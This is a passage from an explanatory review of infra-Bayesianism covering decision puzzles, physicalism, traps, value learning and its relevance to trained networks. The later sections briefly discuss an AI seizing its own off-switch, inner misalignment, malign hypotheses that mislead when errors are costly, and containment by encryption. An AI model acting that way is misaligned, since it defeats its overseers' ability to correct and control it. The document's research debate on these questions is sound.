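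An infra-Bayesian agent that left the prediction to Murphy would do as badly as the causal agent. Murphy would leave the opaque box empty, so in the worst case the agent would get nothing for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Appel and Kosoy's early solution was the Nirvana trick, which adds an imaginary outcome with infinite reward that the agent reaches whenever it falsifies Omega's prediction. Murphy therefore never picks a prediction that the agent will falsify.

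| The agent's policy | Reward if Omega predicted one box | Reward if Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes one box. Matolcsi counted problems of this kind as a clear success for the theory.

### Whether the answer was put in by hand

A commenter on Matolcsi's review disagreed, arguing that modellers who want to ignore the cases in which Omega is wrong can cross them out. Giving those cases infinite reward, so that the worst-case rule ignores them, has the same effect and only looks like a derivation. The commenter thought the trick would be informative if the infinite reward arose naturally from the theory, but considered it an artificial addition.

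A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* observed that the agent seems to behave like an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to worlds where Omega errs. The reply was that this is correct for Newcomb's problem, but not for some other problems. The result for Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on pessimism, since an agent that assumed the best case would get the same figures, $1,000,000 and $1,000, if a false prediction carried an infinite penalty.

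Kosoy's reply to the commenter made a technical point and a more important one about learning. The technical point was that the theory no longer needs the infinite reward, because the transitions that follow a false prediction can vanish. Gelb works this out in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025). Gelb's hypotheses consist of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that they may sum to less than 1. Each state of the world includes the policy that Omega predicted. If the agent departs from that policy, every possible next state has probability zero and the history stops.

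Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. This probability adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, so Murphy does not benefit from choosing a prediction that the agent will falsify. Ordinary losses run from 0 to 1, so a contradiction counts the same as the best ordinary outcome.

This is tidier, but it doesn't answer the commenter, because a modeller still has to write the rule that false predictions lead nowhere. Gelb also points out that the resulting law is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box. The commenter is therefore largely right about a single round of the original problem. In the theory's defence, the rule only restates the assumption that Omega is never wrong, and it doesn't specify which choice is better.

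The other part of Kosoy's reply is stronger. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory needs. Kosoy thinks this makes them too simple to be a useful comparison, and asks what a learning agent would do if it faced the problem repeatedly. Almost any standard reinforcement-learning agent learns to take one box in the repeated Newcomb problem, because doing so brings more reward. But such agents fail at other repeated games with predictors. Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian agent provably converges to the best reward in every repeated game that meets a condition called pseudocausality.

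Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by James Bell and others that supports the first half of this claim. Agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, those that still look best once the environment predicts them. The best policy isn't always ratifiable, and some agents never settle.

### Two games that standard learners get wrong

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that sees heads gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. But an agent that always pays makes an average of $4,950 a round, and one that always refuses makes nothing.

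The infra-Bayesian agent compares complete policies before the coin lands. If a contradiction counts as $10,000, the best outcome in the game, Gelb's calculation in dollars is:

| Policy after heads | Average if the prediction is right | Average if the prediction is wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

Murphy prefers the correct prediction in both rows, and the agent pays.

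The second game is XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter asking for $1,000 in just two cases: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though paying has no effect on whether it does. Agents that pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose an average of $10,990 a round, while agents that refuse lose an average of $10,000. The infra-Bayesian and causal agents both refuse.

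Of the three problems, causal decision theory gets only the blackmail problem right, and evidential decision theory gets only Newcomb's problem right. The infra-Bayesian agent gets all three right with a single procedure, which is much better evidence for the theory than solving Newcomb's problem alone. Gelb compares it to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Functional decision theory recommends the best policy in all of Gelb's examples, but Gelb argues that the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage of being defined precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent.

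Gelb also gives a general theorem for pseudocausal problems. As the agent's horizon grows, the lowest loss a policy can guarantee under the infra-Bayesian law approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. Policies that are optimal for the law in this limit are also optimal for the problem. An agent with low regret on the law will therefore come close to the best possible result.

The theorem doesn't provide a practical algorithm, and it requires the agent to have the right law among its hypotheses. Kosoy acknowledged in the reply to the commenter that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for agents to meet, not a specific method. An agent could meet it by using Exp3 to try out whole policies, but Kosoy dismissed this as blind trial and error. When Kosoy replied, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the kind of law that counterfactual mugging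 requires.

The existing code doesn't fill this gap. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent changed its choice at that threshold. But they had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also say their regret bounds are still linear, meaning the bound on regret per round doesn't shrink towards zero.

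In *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles*, a 2025 blog post, an outsider to the programme complains that leading researchers showed little interest in implementing this part of the theory. According to the post, they preferred to prove regret bounds and treated the question as uninteresting or already solved. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it is consistent with the fact that no learning agent has been shown to solve counterfactual mugging.

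### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

The infra-Bayesian agent fails at one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take just the second box when it is full, because Omega then always fills it, so what the agent would do if the box were empty doesn't matter.

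Here Murphy can suppose that Omega predicted the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full box, and so left the box empty. An agent that never sees a full box cannot falsify this prediction. The worst case is then an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one, and the most it can guarantee is the $1,000 in the other box. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one way of responding to a full box over the other, and may adopt the wrong one.

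This problem violates pseudocausality, which roughly means that outcomes may depend on the agent's policy only through situations that can occur with non-zero probability. Gelb's formal version requires an optimal policy such that any other policy that never visibly departs from it is also optimal. In the transparent problem, compare an agent that always takes both boxes with one that takes both when the second is empty and only the second when it is full. The first agent always sees the second box empty and takes both, as the other agent would have done in that situation, but it gets $1,000 while the other gets $1,000,000.

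A little noise fixes the problem if the game is repeated. If Omega fills the box 1% of the time even for agents that would take both, every round gives the agent a small chance to see a full box and prove a false prediction wrong. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome and 1 is getting nothing, the worst-case average loss of an agent that takes only the full box is about 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000. An agent that always takes both boxes stays at 0.99. Matolcsi considered the original failure relatively minor for this reason.

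The commenter thought the failure was more serious, because it suggested that the Nirvana trick only returns what the modeller puts in. Kosoy was inclined to accept the failure. A learning agent that observes something its hypothesis ruled out has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. To solve the noiseless problem, an agent would have to keep following a plan based on a hypothesis it had just seen refuted. Kosoy suspects this is provably impossible for any learner, but nobody has proved it yet.

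Kosoy also argued that a decision theory needn't succeed at every problem someone can invent. Yudkowsky gave the example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Failing it doesn't make an agent irrational, so a theory needs some standard for which problems are fair. Kosoy proposed including pseudocausality in that standard. The commenter replied that a good learner should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. They disagree about what to demand of a rational agent, and mathematics can't settle that unless someone proves Kosoy's impossibility conjecture.

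This defence applies only to ordinary infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy first extended it to infra-Bayesian physicalism, then withdrew that part after Ogren pointed out the mistake. In a simple repeated version of the transparent problem, a physicalist agent would take only the full box, but it can still fail in more complicated cases. In one example, an agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A physicalist agent might take both boxes because it regards a version of itself that pressed the unintended button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

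### Other learning agents

Infra-Bayesianism guarantees a learner a minimum payoff when it plays against another learning agent, though Kosoy calls the basic result disappointing. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Either player can secure at least 1 a round by always defecting, and an infra-Bayesian learner will get at least that much. The guarantee does not ensure that the players reach the better result of 2 each.

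Kosoy later described infra-Bayesian haggling, a method by which the agents would converge to outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Kosoy hadn't yet written out a full proof, and the result depended on assumptions about the learning algorithm that were not yet well understood. Kosoy also noted that the agents seemed to try things until something worked, without really learning how the other agent thinks.

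Kosoy has also had to explain why the theory focuses on repeated games, since much of the interest in Newcomb's problem concerns agents that meet only once. One reason is that an agent needs evidence to learn, and repetition is the simplest way to provide it. Another is Demski's idea that an agent can rehearse a situation many times in thought before facing it once in reality. If that works, results about repeated games could also apply to single encounters. But Kosoy had only vague ideas about the hardest case, in which agents meet once, can read each other's source code, and have to learn from experience what source code means.

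### The agent's model of itself

An infra-Bayesian agent does not need to model itself in full, because a law can describe other parts of the world while leaving the agent's own workings unspecified. But the agent still describes everything in terms of its actions and observations, as though it stood outside the world and communicated with it through a fixed channel.

This starting point causes problems for AIXI, which has to predict its own stream of observations. Even if the laws of physics have a short description, AIXI also needs to describe where in the universe its observations occur, and that description can be very long. Matolcsi points out that this slows learning and biases the agent towards believing that it occupies a special place. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Ogren gives the example of an absurd hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every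 pixel in the agent's camera shows the same colour. An agent that starts from its pixels can state this hypothesis briefly, so it gives the hypothesis far too much weight.

Physicalism starts from the universe instead. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel introduced an operation called the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and works out which computations the universe is running. In Ogren's explanation, the universe is running "7 × 9" if its physical history is consistent with only one answer. If someone enters 7 × 9 on a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the history is consistent only with 63. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, the computation isn't running. The agent is itself a computation, so it can use the same method to locate itself in the universe.

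This also offers a solution to what researchers call an ontological crisis. An agent that cares about people might learn chemistry and find that its new model contains only atoms. Its goals would then no longer refer to anything. A physicalist agent's goals are about which computations are running, so they keep their meaning when its model of physics changes. Matolcsi was impressed that this solution came out of work on a different problem, but disliked having to accept that everything of value is a computation. The agent wouldn't care, for instance, if the moments of a person's life ran on different computers a thousand years apart.

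Ogren lists several more problems that physicalism handles, such as how an agent can care about things it never observes and use its own existence as evidence. He argues that one theory would be unlikely to solve so many problems by accident, so physicalism may reflect something deep about agents. The argument is weaker than it looks, because many of these problems arise from describing the world through the agent's own observations. A theory that doesn't start from those observations could be expected to fix several of them at once.

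So far physicalism mostly offers definitions. Matolcsi found no real proofs that it solves the problem of locating the agent, and he wasn't sure the argument was free of sleight of hand. Kosoy has since written that the learning theory of physicalism had not yet been described.

In the original version of physicalism, an agent can't assign negative value to any computation, so it can't regard torture as worse than nothing. Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Ogren's 2025 variant removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform.

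### Counterfactuals

An agent that weighs its options has to consider what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. This is awkward for an agent that can prove facts about itself. Suppose it can take $5 or $10. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because the first part is false. The proof could then lead the agent to take the $5.

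Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because a law assigns possible outcomes to every policy, including those the agent won't adopt. Matolcsi accepts that the puzzle disappears for a physicalist agent, but he doubts that it matters much for alignment.

Demski thought a harder puzzle, Troll Bridge, was still open. In this puzzle, a troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it because of an inconsistency in the agent's logic. An agent that reasons by formal proof can conclude that crossing would show its logic to be inconsistent, so it never crosses, even though the bridge is safe. An agent has to "respect logic" to face the puzzle in this form, for example by giving probability 1 to any statement with a short enough proof. Infra-Bayesian agents don't have to do this, and Demski didn't see how to make them.

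Kosoy asked for a concrete situation in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail as a result. Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming such an agent would do badly. If the troll punished the agent repeatedly, the agent would probably discard the hypotheses that led it astray and learn to cross. Demski objected that this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. A highly capable learner presumably does some kind of logical reasoning internally, and he wanted a theory of how that reasoning avoids the trap.

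Demski and Kosoy therefore want different things from a solution. Kosoy would be satisfied with a proof that the agent ends up acting well, which the theory can provide for many problems. Demski also wants an account of good reasoning about actions not taken, which the theory doesn't provide. He argued that people who study counterfactuals should want such an account, but didn't claim that alignment was likely to require one. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

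### Traps

Matolcsi considers traps the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a realistic agent. An agent that suspects every action except one will kill it may repeat the safe action forever, because it can't test the suspicion without risking its life. With a different prior, the same agent might confidently try everything and soon die, before observation could correct it.

Infra-Bayesianism's learning theorems assume there are no traps, meaning actions that permanently limit what an agent can achieve. Worst-case reasoning can't help an agent that suspects every action might be a trap. Aryal and colleagues ran an experiment in which one arm, which they call a trap, had a small chance of losing 1,000. This doesn't test the problem, because the loss doesn't affect the agent's later options.

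In 2023, Matolcsi described Kosoy's plans for traps as unexplored ideas that would need a separate theory. Kosoy has since outlined one. An agent can't safely experiment with a trap such as a cliff, but it can usually experiment with calculations, because running a program rarely does harm. It could therefore learn mathematics by trial and error, then use what it learned to plan sensibly under its prior beliefs about the physical world. This would help an agent that has reasonable beliefs but can't work out what they imply, though not one whose prior is wrong about where the cliff is.

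### Learning what people value

Some alignment proposals have an AI system learn people's values and then act on them. In an online discussion, a newcomer to the theory asked how an infra-Bayesian agent would handle its uncertainty about those values. The newcomer wondered whether Murphy would always choose the most pessimistic values that fit the evidence, and whether the agent would then decide that learning more was pointless because Murphy would make things bad regardless.

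The discussion didn't settle these questions, but a simple example answers them for one case. Suppose people want either A or B, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for providing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If it guesses, even at random, it can't guarantee more than 1/2. Asking people which they want reduces its reward by 0.1. If the agent's law requires them to answer truthfully, asking guarantees 0.9, so the agent asks. If the law allows any answer, Murphy can make the answers uninformative, so the agent doesn't ask. Learning about values is therefore worthwhile only if the agent's laws link the evidence to the values, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't specify that link.

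A commenter in the discussion argued that if an agent reasons from the worst case, people may find it harder to check and correct the values it has learned. People judge learned values partly by whether the values make sense to them, and those that would make such an agent behave well may look strange.

Demski had a different concern, that people's values change as they think. He saw it as an advantage that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need people's exact preferences on its list, but he thought the agent should also allow for preferences that people legitimately revise over time. Kosoy found it fairly easy to imagine having one fixed set of preferences, apart from some inconsistency about how much the future matters, and suspected that philosophical deliberation might be partly for show. If Demski is right, the theory needs an extension that nobody has worked out. Kosoy's hypothetical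 method for learning a user's values, Physicalist Superimitation, relies on physicalism as well as the core theory.

### When people should be imprecise

People sometimes cite infra-Bayesianism as a reason for humans to hold imprecise beliefs, because the world is more complex than any human mind, so human beliefs are always non-realizable. This came up in an online discussion about how to choose between altruistic projects whose long-term effects are very unclear.

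One participant, who favoured imprecise beliefs, doubted that the theory helped. They argued that every belief about the world is non-realizable, so non-realizability can't show which beliefs should be ranges and which should be single numbers, or how wide a range should be. Another thought that people should use ranges only when the extra precision of a single number would mislead them enough to justify a more complicated model, and added that a person's best guess still matters when they have to choose between two options. The first replied that claims about which method leads to better decisions usually assume precise probabilities from the start.

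The decision can depend on how wide the range is. Suppose a donor thinks a grant could do anything from causing 10 deaths to saving 50 lives. The worst-case rule favours keeping the money. If the worst case were saving one life, the rule would favour giving. An infra-Bayesian agent gets its ranges from the laws in its prior, and the theory doesn't determine which laws a person should start with.

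Infra-Bayesianism's main argument for worst-case reasoning is also weaker for a donor who makes a single large grant and may never find out what it did. The regret guarantees apply only to agents that face a long series of decisions and see the results, so they can learn which laws hold.

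## Whether it bears on trained neural networks

AI companies produce their most capable systems by training large neural networks, and nobody designs the reasoning that a network ends up using. Infra-Bayesianism is about ideal agents whose reasoning is fully specified. Proofs about these agents are useful for trained networks only if the agents and networks are connected somehow. Matolcsi gave the usual argument for a connection in his 2023 review, though he doubts that it works.

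### An argument from chess

Nobody can predict how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, will answer a chess opening from its millions of numerical settings, or how Garry Kasparov will answer it from the state of his brain. But perfect chess has a simple description, called minimax. A minimax player considers every possible continuation, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result.

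Minimax would take far too long to run on chess, but people can still prove things about how it would play. For example, it would never lose to the scholar's mate, a four-move attack that beats careless beginners, because a sound defence exists. Anyone who thinks AlphaZero and Kasparov play roughly like minimax can predict that they won't lose to this attack either.

The case for infra-Bayesianism extends this reasoning to AI in general. It makes three claims, and a critic can deny any of them:

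- A very capable AI system will behave approximately like some ideal agent.
- The ideal agent is easier to analyse than the system.
- What researchers prove about the ideal agent will be roughly true of the system.

The claim about ease of analysis is the least disputed, but an ideal can be easy to analyse because it leaves out what matters. In a forum debate, one participant compared Bayesian models of agents to a model in which all animals are infinitely large, which would be a poor guide to real animals. Another replied that ideas such as costly signalling are hard to state clearly without a formal model of beliefs and preferences, so critics should judge each use of a model separately.

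Whether a proof carries over depends on how much damage small departures from the ideal can do. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the environment has no memory, a system that takes the ideal action in 99% of rounds, and any action in the rest, loses on average at most 0.01 more per round than the ideal agent's guarantee. But if some action leads to a trap in every round, a system that takes that action with 1% probability each round has a 63% chance of being trapped within 100 rounds.

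Even a good approximation may not predict much. If several chess moves lead to a draw against perfect play, minimax rates them equally, so it can't predict which one Kasparov would choose.

### Napoleon and his schoolteacher

Matolcsi's main objection is to the claim that capable systems approximate an ideal. He accepts the claim in principle, but doubts that systems will be close enough to the ideal by the time they become dangerous. He expects the first AI systems able to defeat humanity to be about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear weapons designer Edward Teller combined, with an immense capacity to copy themselves.

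Napoleon approximated a Bayesian agent in the weak sense that he pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. He may have been slightly closer to an infra-Bayesian agent, since people often prepare for the worst and decline to put a number on their uncertainty. But Matolcsi doubts that knowing which theory fit him better would have helped British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. The useful part of either theory would have been the rough idea that he had goals and beliefs and usually acted on them. Matolcsi expects the first transformative AI to be a mass of improvised rules, as Napoleon was, but a stranger one.

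A reader asked Matolcsi whether AI systems trained mostly on harmless data would become Bayesian, given how pessimistic an infra-Bayesian agent is. Matolcsi thought Kosoy would reply that no system can be fully Bayesian, because none can hold complete descriptions of the world. He suspected that useful laws would also need too much detail for any real system to be fully infra-Bayesian. The important question is which ideal gives a clearer picture of a messy system. Kosoy guessed that treating real systems as approximate infra-Bayesians would be informative, while Matolcsi expected only the basic Bayesian idea of updating on evidence to be useful.

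The choice of ideal could matter for whether an AI comes to believe it is living in a simulation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that an agent like AIXI could become convinced that it was, because its prior favours worlds in which its own observations are easy to locate. A physicalist agent doesn't have this bias, so the argument doesn't work on it, though other arguments might. Matolcsi said he had no idea what an advanced AI produced by deep learning would conclude. The two ideals give different predictions, and nothing yet indicates which, if either, a trained network would follow.

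The Napoleon objection is strongest against using the theory to predict how the systems companies are already training will behave. It is weaker if people can deliberately build a system that stays close to the ideal, or can work out mathematically how close a trained network comes to it.

### Two ways to close the gap

Kosoy hopes that a good mathematical theory of deep learning might show in what respects trained networks approximate an ideal agent. Kosoy also hopes that researchers might instead build powerful AI on principles they understand from the start.

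Kosoy has been fairly optimistic about developing a theory of deep learning. The forum user who asked Yudkowsky about infra-Bayesianism in 2022 quoted Kosoy's view that there had been considerable progress and that a pretty good theory would probably exist within a decade. Matolcsi would welcome such a theory but doubts that it would lead back to infra-Bayesianism. He thinks even a very successful theory of the human brain would describe something very different from an ideal agent.

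Kosoy made a bolder claim in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. Kosoy claimed that for every reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm, the average regret over some natural prior vanishes as the horizon grows. Kosoy said that this includes algorithms based on deep learning, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. As a lead, Kosoy cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a three-layer network trained on a fixed set of data can learn anything that a similar network with smooth enough components can express.

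This claim depends heavily on the word "natural", because every policy looks good under some prior. For example, an agent that always turns left has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to left being best. The claim can't predict anything until someone describes the prior for deep learning independently of what the networks do. It also concerns ordinary Bayesian regret, so if Kosoy is right, trained networks approximate Bayesian agents in some sense. Showing that infra-Bayesian agents are a better model of them would require a further argument.

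Matolcsi also expects opaque training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone devises one that people understand. He could easily imagine something replacing deep learning, but would be "profoundly surprised" if the replacement were clean and comprehensible. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained networks, and the infra-Bayesian algorithms with proven efficiency cover only a few narrow classes of problem.

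### Why trained networks generalise

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant to alignment. Demski challenged him in the 2021 LessWrong exchange about partial models described earlier, and suggested infra-Bayesianism as a theory without some of the older theory's limitations.

Shah's central complaint was that theorists hadn't explained why networks generalise, meaning why they do well on data they haven't seen. A large network can learn to recognise handwritten digits and then correctly identify new ones. But if someone assigns the training labels at random, the same network can memorise them, and it then has only about a 10% chance of being right about a new image. The network and the training method are the same in both cases, so a theorem has to assume something about the data to explain why the network generalises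 in the first case. Shah thought that theorists were reluctant to make such assumptions.

Demski agreed that infra-Bayesianism isn't designed to find the particular regularity that networks exploit, but argued that a useful partial model could supply the missing assumption. For handwritten digits, a law might link the label to the arrangement of the strokes without specifying the thickness of the pen. No such law holds for random labels. Demski thought it at least plausible that networks succeed for related reasons.

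Shah came to think that infra-Bayesianism might eventually help. But the existence of a useful law doesn't explain why training finds it when memorising would fit the data equally well. Demski separately guessed that a large network is like a mixture of many random sub-models, and that training removes the ones that fit badly. The rest would resemble what a Bayesian believes after seeing the data, so he would expect them to generalise. Shah thought it was no less surprising for a huge mixture to generalise than for any other huge program to do so. Even if Demski's guess is right, it describes an approximately Bayesian network and doesn't involve credal sets.

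Demski and Shah also wanted different things from a theory. Demski said that even a full explanation of why neural networks work might not lead to an alternative that could compete with them. He faulted older learning theory for not providing what an argument for alignment needs. Shah said he would count an explanation of neural networks as a success in itself.

### Whether a capable learner needs goals of its own

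Byrnes disagrees with Kosoy about what a capable learning algorithm will look like. He starts from the algorithm he believes the human brain uses, which might plausibly become very capable, and asks how to make it safe. Kosoy starts from a precise requirement that would make an AI system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an AI assistant must not make things worse, by the user's own standards, than if the user had worked alone. The AI and the user share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. Suppose the user correctly believes that they have at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five samples from an accurate model of what the user might do, and picks the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic about the task. Each sample has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster,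 so the chance that the AI picks a disastrous one is at most 5%. The AI acts only if it can show that the benefits outweigh this extra risk.

This is how a guarantee about performance can become a guarantee about safety, and Byrnes accepts that the system would be safe if its predictions were accurate enough. But he is troubled by a more general argument of the same kind, which he found suspiciously easy. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on a suitable objective, and a regret bound limits how badly it can score, so the bound seems to rule out the seizure without referring to it. Kosoy replied with the comparison to cryptography, where proofs cover every possible attack without listing them but take a lot of work.

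Byrnes then gave a more specific reason for doubt. Suppose that some class of advanced AI systems would go wrong when their picture of the world changed, unless they had a special feature to prevent it. If going wrong meant a poor score, no one could prove a good regret bound for the whole class. A proof would have to rely on the special feature, so researchers would still have to understand that particular failure. This argument seems correct, and Kosoy could accept it without giving up on regret bounds. But it means that if the hard problems affect every sufficiently capable algorithm, regret bounds don't let researchers avoid them.

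He thinks they do. To judge an idea its user is about to type, the assistant may need to have already had that idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes doubts that an algorithm can do this just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. It would have to try out lines of thought, learn which ones are fruitful and set itself subgoals. He calls this "RL-on-thoughts", meaning reinforcement learning in which the rewarded actions are thoughts. A system that plans this way might work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep thinking. Its goals could then differ from the objective its designers gave it, which is known as the inner alignment problem.

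Kosoy agreed that a capable learner needs to choose its own thoughts, and said this was the purpose of the agent that can run programs and learn from their outputs. But Kosoy didn't accept that the Bayesian picture excludes inner misalignment, which appears there as malign hypotheses in the prior. Such a hypothesis might predict well enough for the agent to rely on it, then give a false prediction when an error does great harm.

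Byrnes described Kosoy as thinking about a particular class of algorithms, similar to Bayesian updating. Kosoy objected that the class was defined by requirements, which an algorithm could meet regardless of its internal workings. The correction is fair, but it doesn't resolve the practical disagreement. Nobody has yet proved a useful regret bound for a learner that chooses its own thoughts in a realistically complex world, or shown that such a proof is impossible.

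Another gap is that the guarantees cover only the outputs the designers intended, such as text on a screen. An AI might also affect the world by exploiting a bug in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while they stay encrypted, but this is extremely slow.

Byrnes said that he had little confidence in his own criticisms and that Kosoy should carry on. He stressed that no one had a plan sure to work, so a plan that would probably fail could still be worth trying.

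### What a competitive version might look like

In a 2025 list of priorities on LessWrong, Demski called for researchers to develop safer technology that the leading AI companies could switch to if their current methods began to look dangerous. The options ranged from small changes to current systems to inventing a new theory. He put scaling up infra-Bayesianism between the two, describing it as an existing theory that would need a "totally groundbreaking implementation". He also wanted demonstrations of systems that avoid the failures seen in current ones.

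Several people doubted that a safer technology could compete. One asked for a historical case of humanity deliberately switching to a less competitive technology because it was safer. Others pointed to safety regulation and stable explosives, which replaced unstable ones once chemists knew how to make them. Demski thought the main obstacle for AI was the cost of large experiments, and that a strong enough safety case might help raise the money.

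Cole Wyeth, the AIXI researcher, expected that an attempt to make infra-Bayesianism compete with language models would look like a cautious adjustment to the later stages of training, in which a company turns a language model into an agent, or to the software around the model. The initial training on text already produces a system that learns patterns from whatever it reads, and he didn't see how infra-Bayesianism would improve pure prediction. He also doubted that theorems about environments without traps had much to do with building a safe language-model agent.

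For example, a company could make such an adjustment by training three models to estimate how good an action is and having the agent judge each action by its lowest estimate. If the estimates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for one action and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for another, the agent takes the first, even though the second has the higher average. This borrows the worst-case rule but doesn't come with a regret bound, because the true value could be below the lowest estimate.

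Wyeth concluded that few of the theorems might still hold for such a system, which would mainly inherit a general pessimism about uncertainty. He said that Michael Cohen, who also works on cautious agents, had sometimes taken almost exactly this approach and seemed to have used infra-Bayesianism as a source of intuition at most. Wyeth wanted people to think about which parts of the theory were worth developing, and didn't intend his remarks as a criticism of it.

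Kosoy replied that building safer language-model agents was not a promising route to aligned AI. Kosoy's best guess for a route was still Physicalist Superimitation, but Kosoy thought researchers would need a complete theory of agents before they could be confident about any approach. Wyeth doubted that anyone could complete such a theory, especially soon. Kosoy answered that "create" would have been a better word than "complete", and that the theory would need to reach something like the current state of computational complexity theory, in which major conjectures remain unproved but researchers know what the central concept is and can apply it to many problems.

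Much of this disagreement was about which question to ask. Wyeth also thought safer language-model agents probably wouldn't work. He had only been discussing what Demski's plan would require. He didn't expect transparent Bayesian methods to match huge opaque models any time soon at tasks such as predicting language, though he allowed that a correct theory of agency might change this.

Demski thought Wyeth lacked imagination. Current methods often reward a language model for a whole chain of reasoning that leads to a good result. This resembles model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without learning how the world works. Demski suggested network designs closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. He thought such a system might be easier to inspect, but called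 the idea very speculative. Wyeth thought this approach would have a hard time catching up with language models quickly. He expected it to be less transparent by default, although a design inspired by infra-Bayesianism might be an exception.

One commenter suggested that the theory could be useful even if it doesn't describe trained networks. Even a very incomplete research programme could give future AI systems a direction to work in, and people could then ask those systems to develop it. People would still need some way to check what the systems produced.

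### Implementations that Kosoy won't discuss

Kosoy refused to speculate in public about heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism, saying the subject seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that spreading information about it could be harmful. Wyeth accepted this but said it seemed to make further progress in the conversation impossible.

The refusal is consistent with Kosoy's other views. According to Byrnes, Kosoy thinks work on regret bounds is as relevant to making AI more capable as to making it safe. A practical recipe for better learning agents could therefore help a company with no interest in proofs of safety, so keeping quiet is reasonable if the recipe might work.

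Outsiders can't tell from Kosoy's silence whether there is a promising design, a vague idea or nothing at all. The silence also covers the question on which public evidence is weakest, whether the theory could improve a trained system. Outsiders can read the theorems and ask a specialist to check them, but they can't check this, and critics such as Wyeth can't find out whether Kosoy has an answer to their objections. A funder shouldn't count the silence against the theory or give the theory credit for undisclosed applications.

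A confidential review might help. Two or three specialists whom both Kosoy and the funder trust could read a private description and report only whether it is specific enough to test and whether it uses the theorems at all. If Kosoy considered even that too risky, the funder would have to judge the programme as pure theory. The public code by Aryal and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because their agent isn't a trained network.

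### What an experiment could measure

As of October 2026, no known published experiment tests infra-Bayesianism on trained neural networks. A 2022 proposal to test the theory's definition of an agent doesn't appear to have led to published results. Wyeth said in the 2025 exchange that he would try to test what kind of pattern-learning a language model acquires, but he was choosing between Solomonoff induction and logical induction, not testing for infra-Bayesianism.

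Kosoy's definition of an agent suggests one measurement. Roughly, a program counts as an agent with a certain goal if it achieves the goal much better than a random program would, and if the goal is simple enough that this isn't a coincidence. Suppose only one random program in a billion does as well as a trained network at reaching some goal, which amounts to about 30 bits of evidence. The network qualifies if the goal can be described in 10 bits, but not if the description takes 40, because the experimenter could then have tailored the goal to fit whatever the network happened to do. An experimenter could apply this test to small networks trained on known goals and see whether it identifies those goals. It would be much harder to apply to a large model, because the result depends on how one generates random programs and measures the length of a description.

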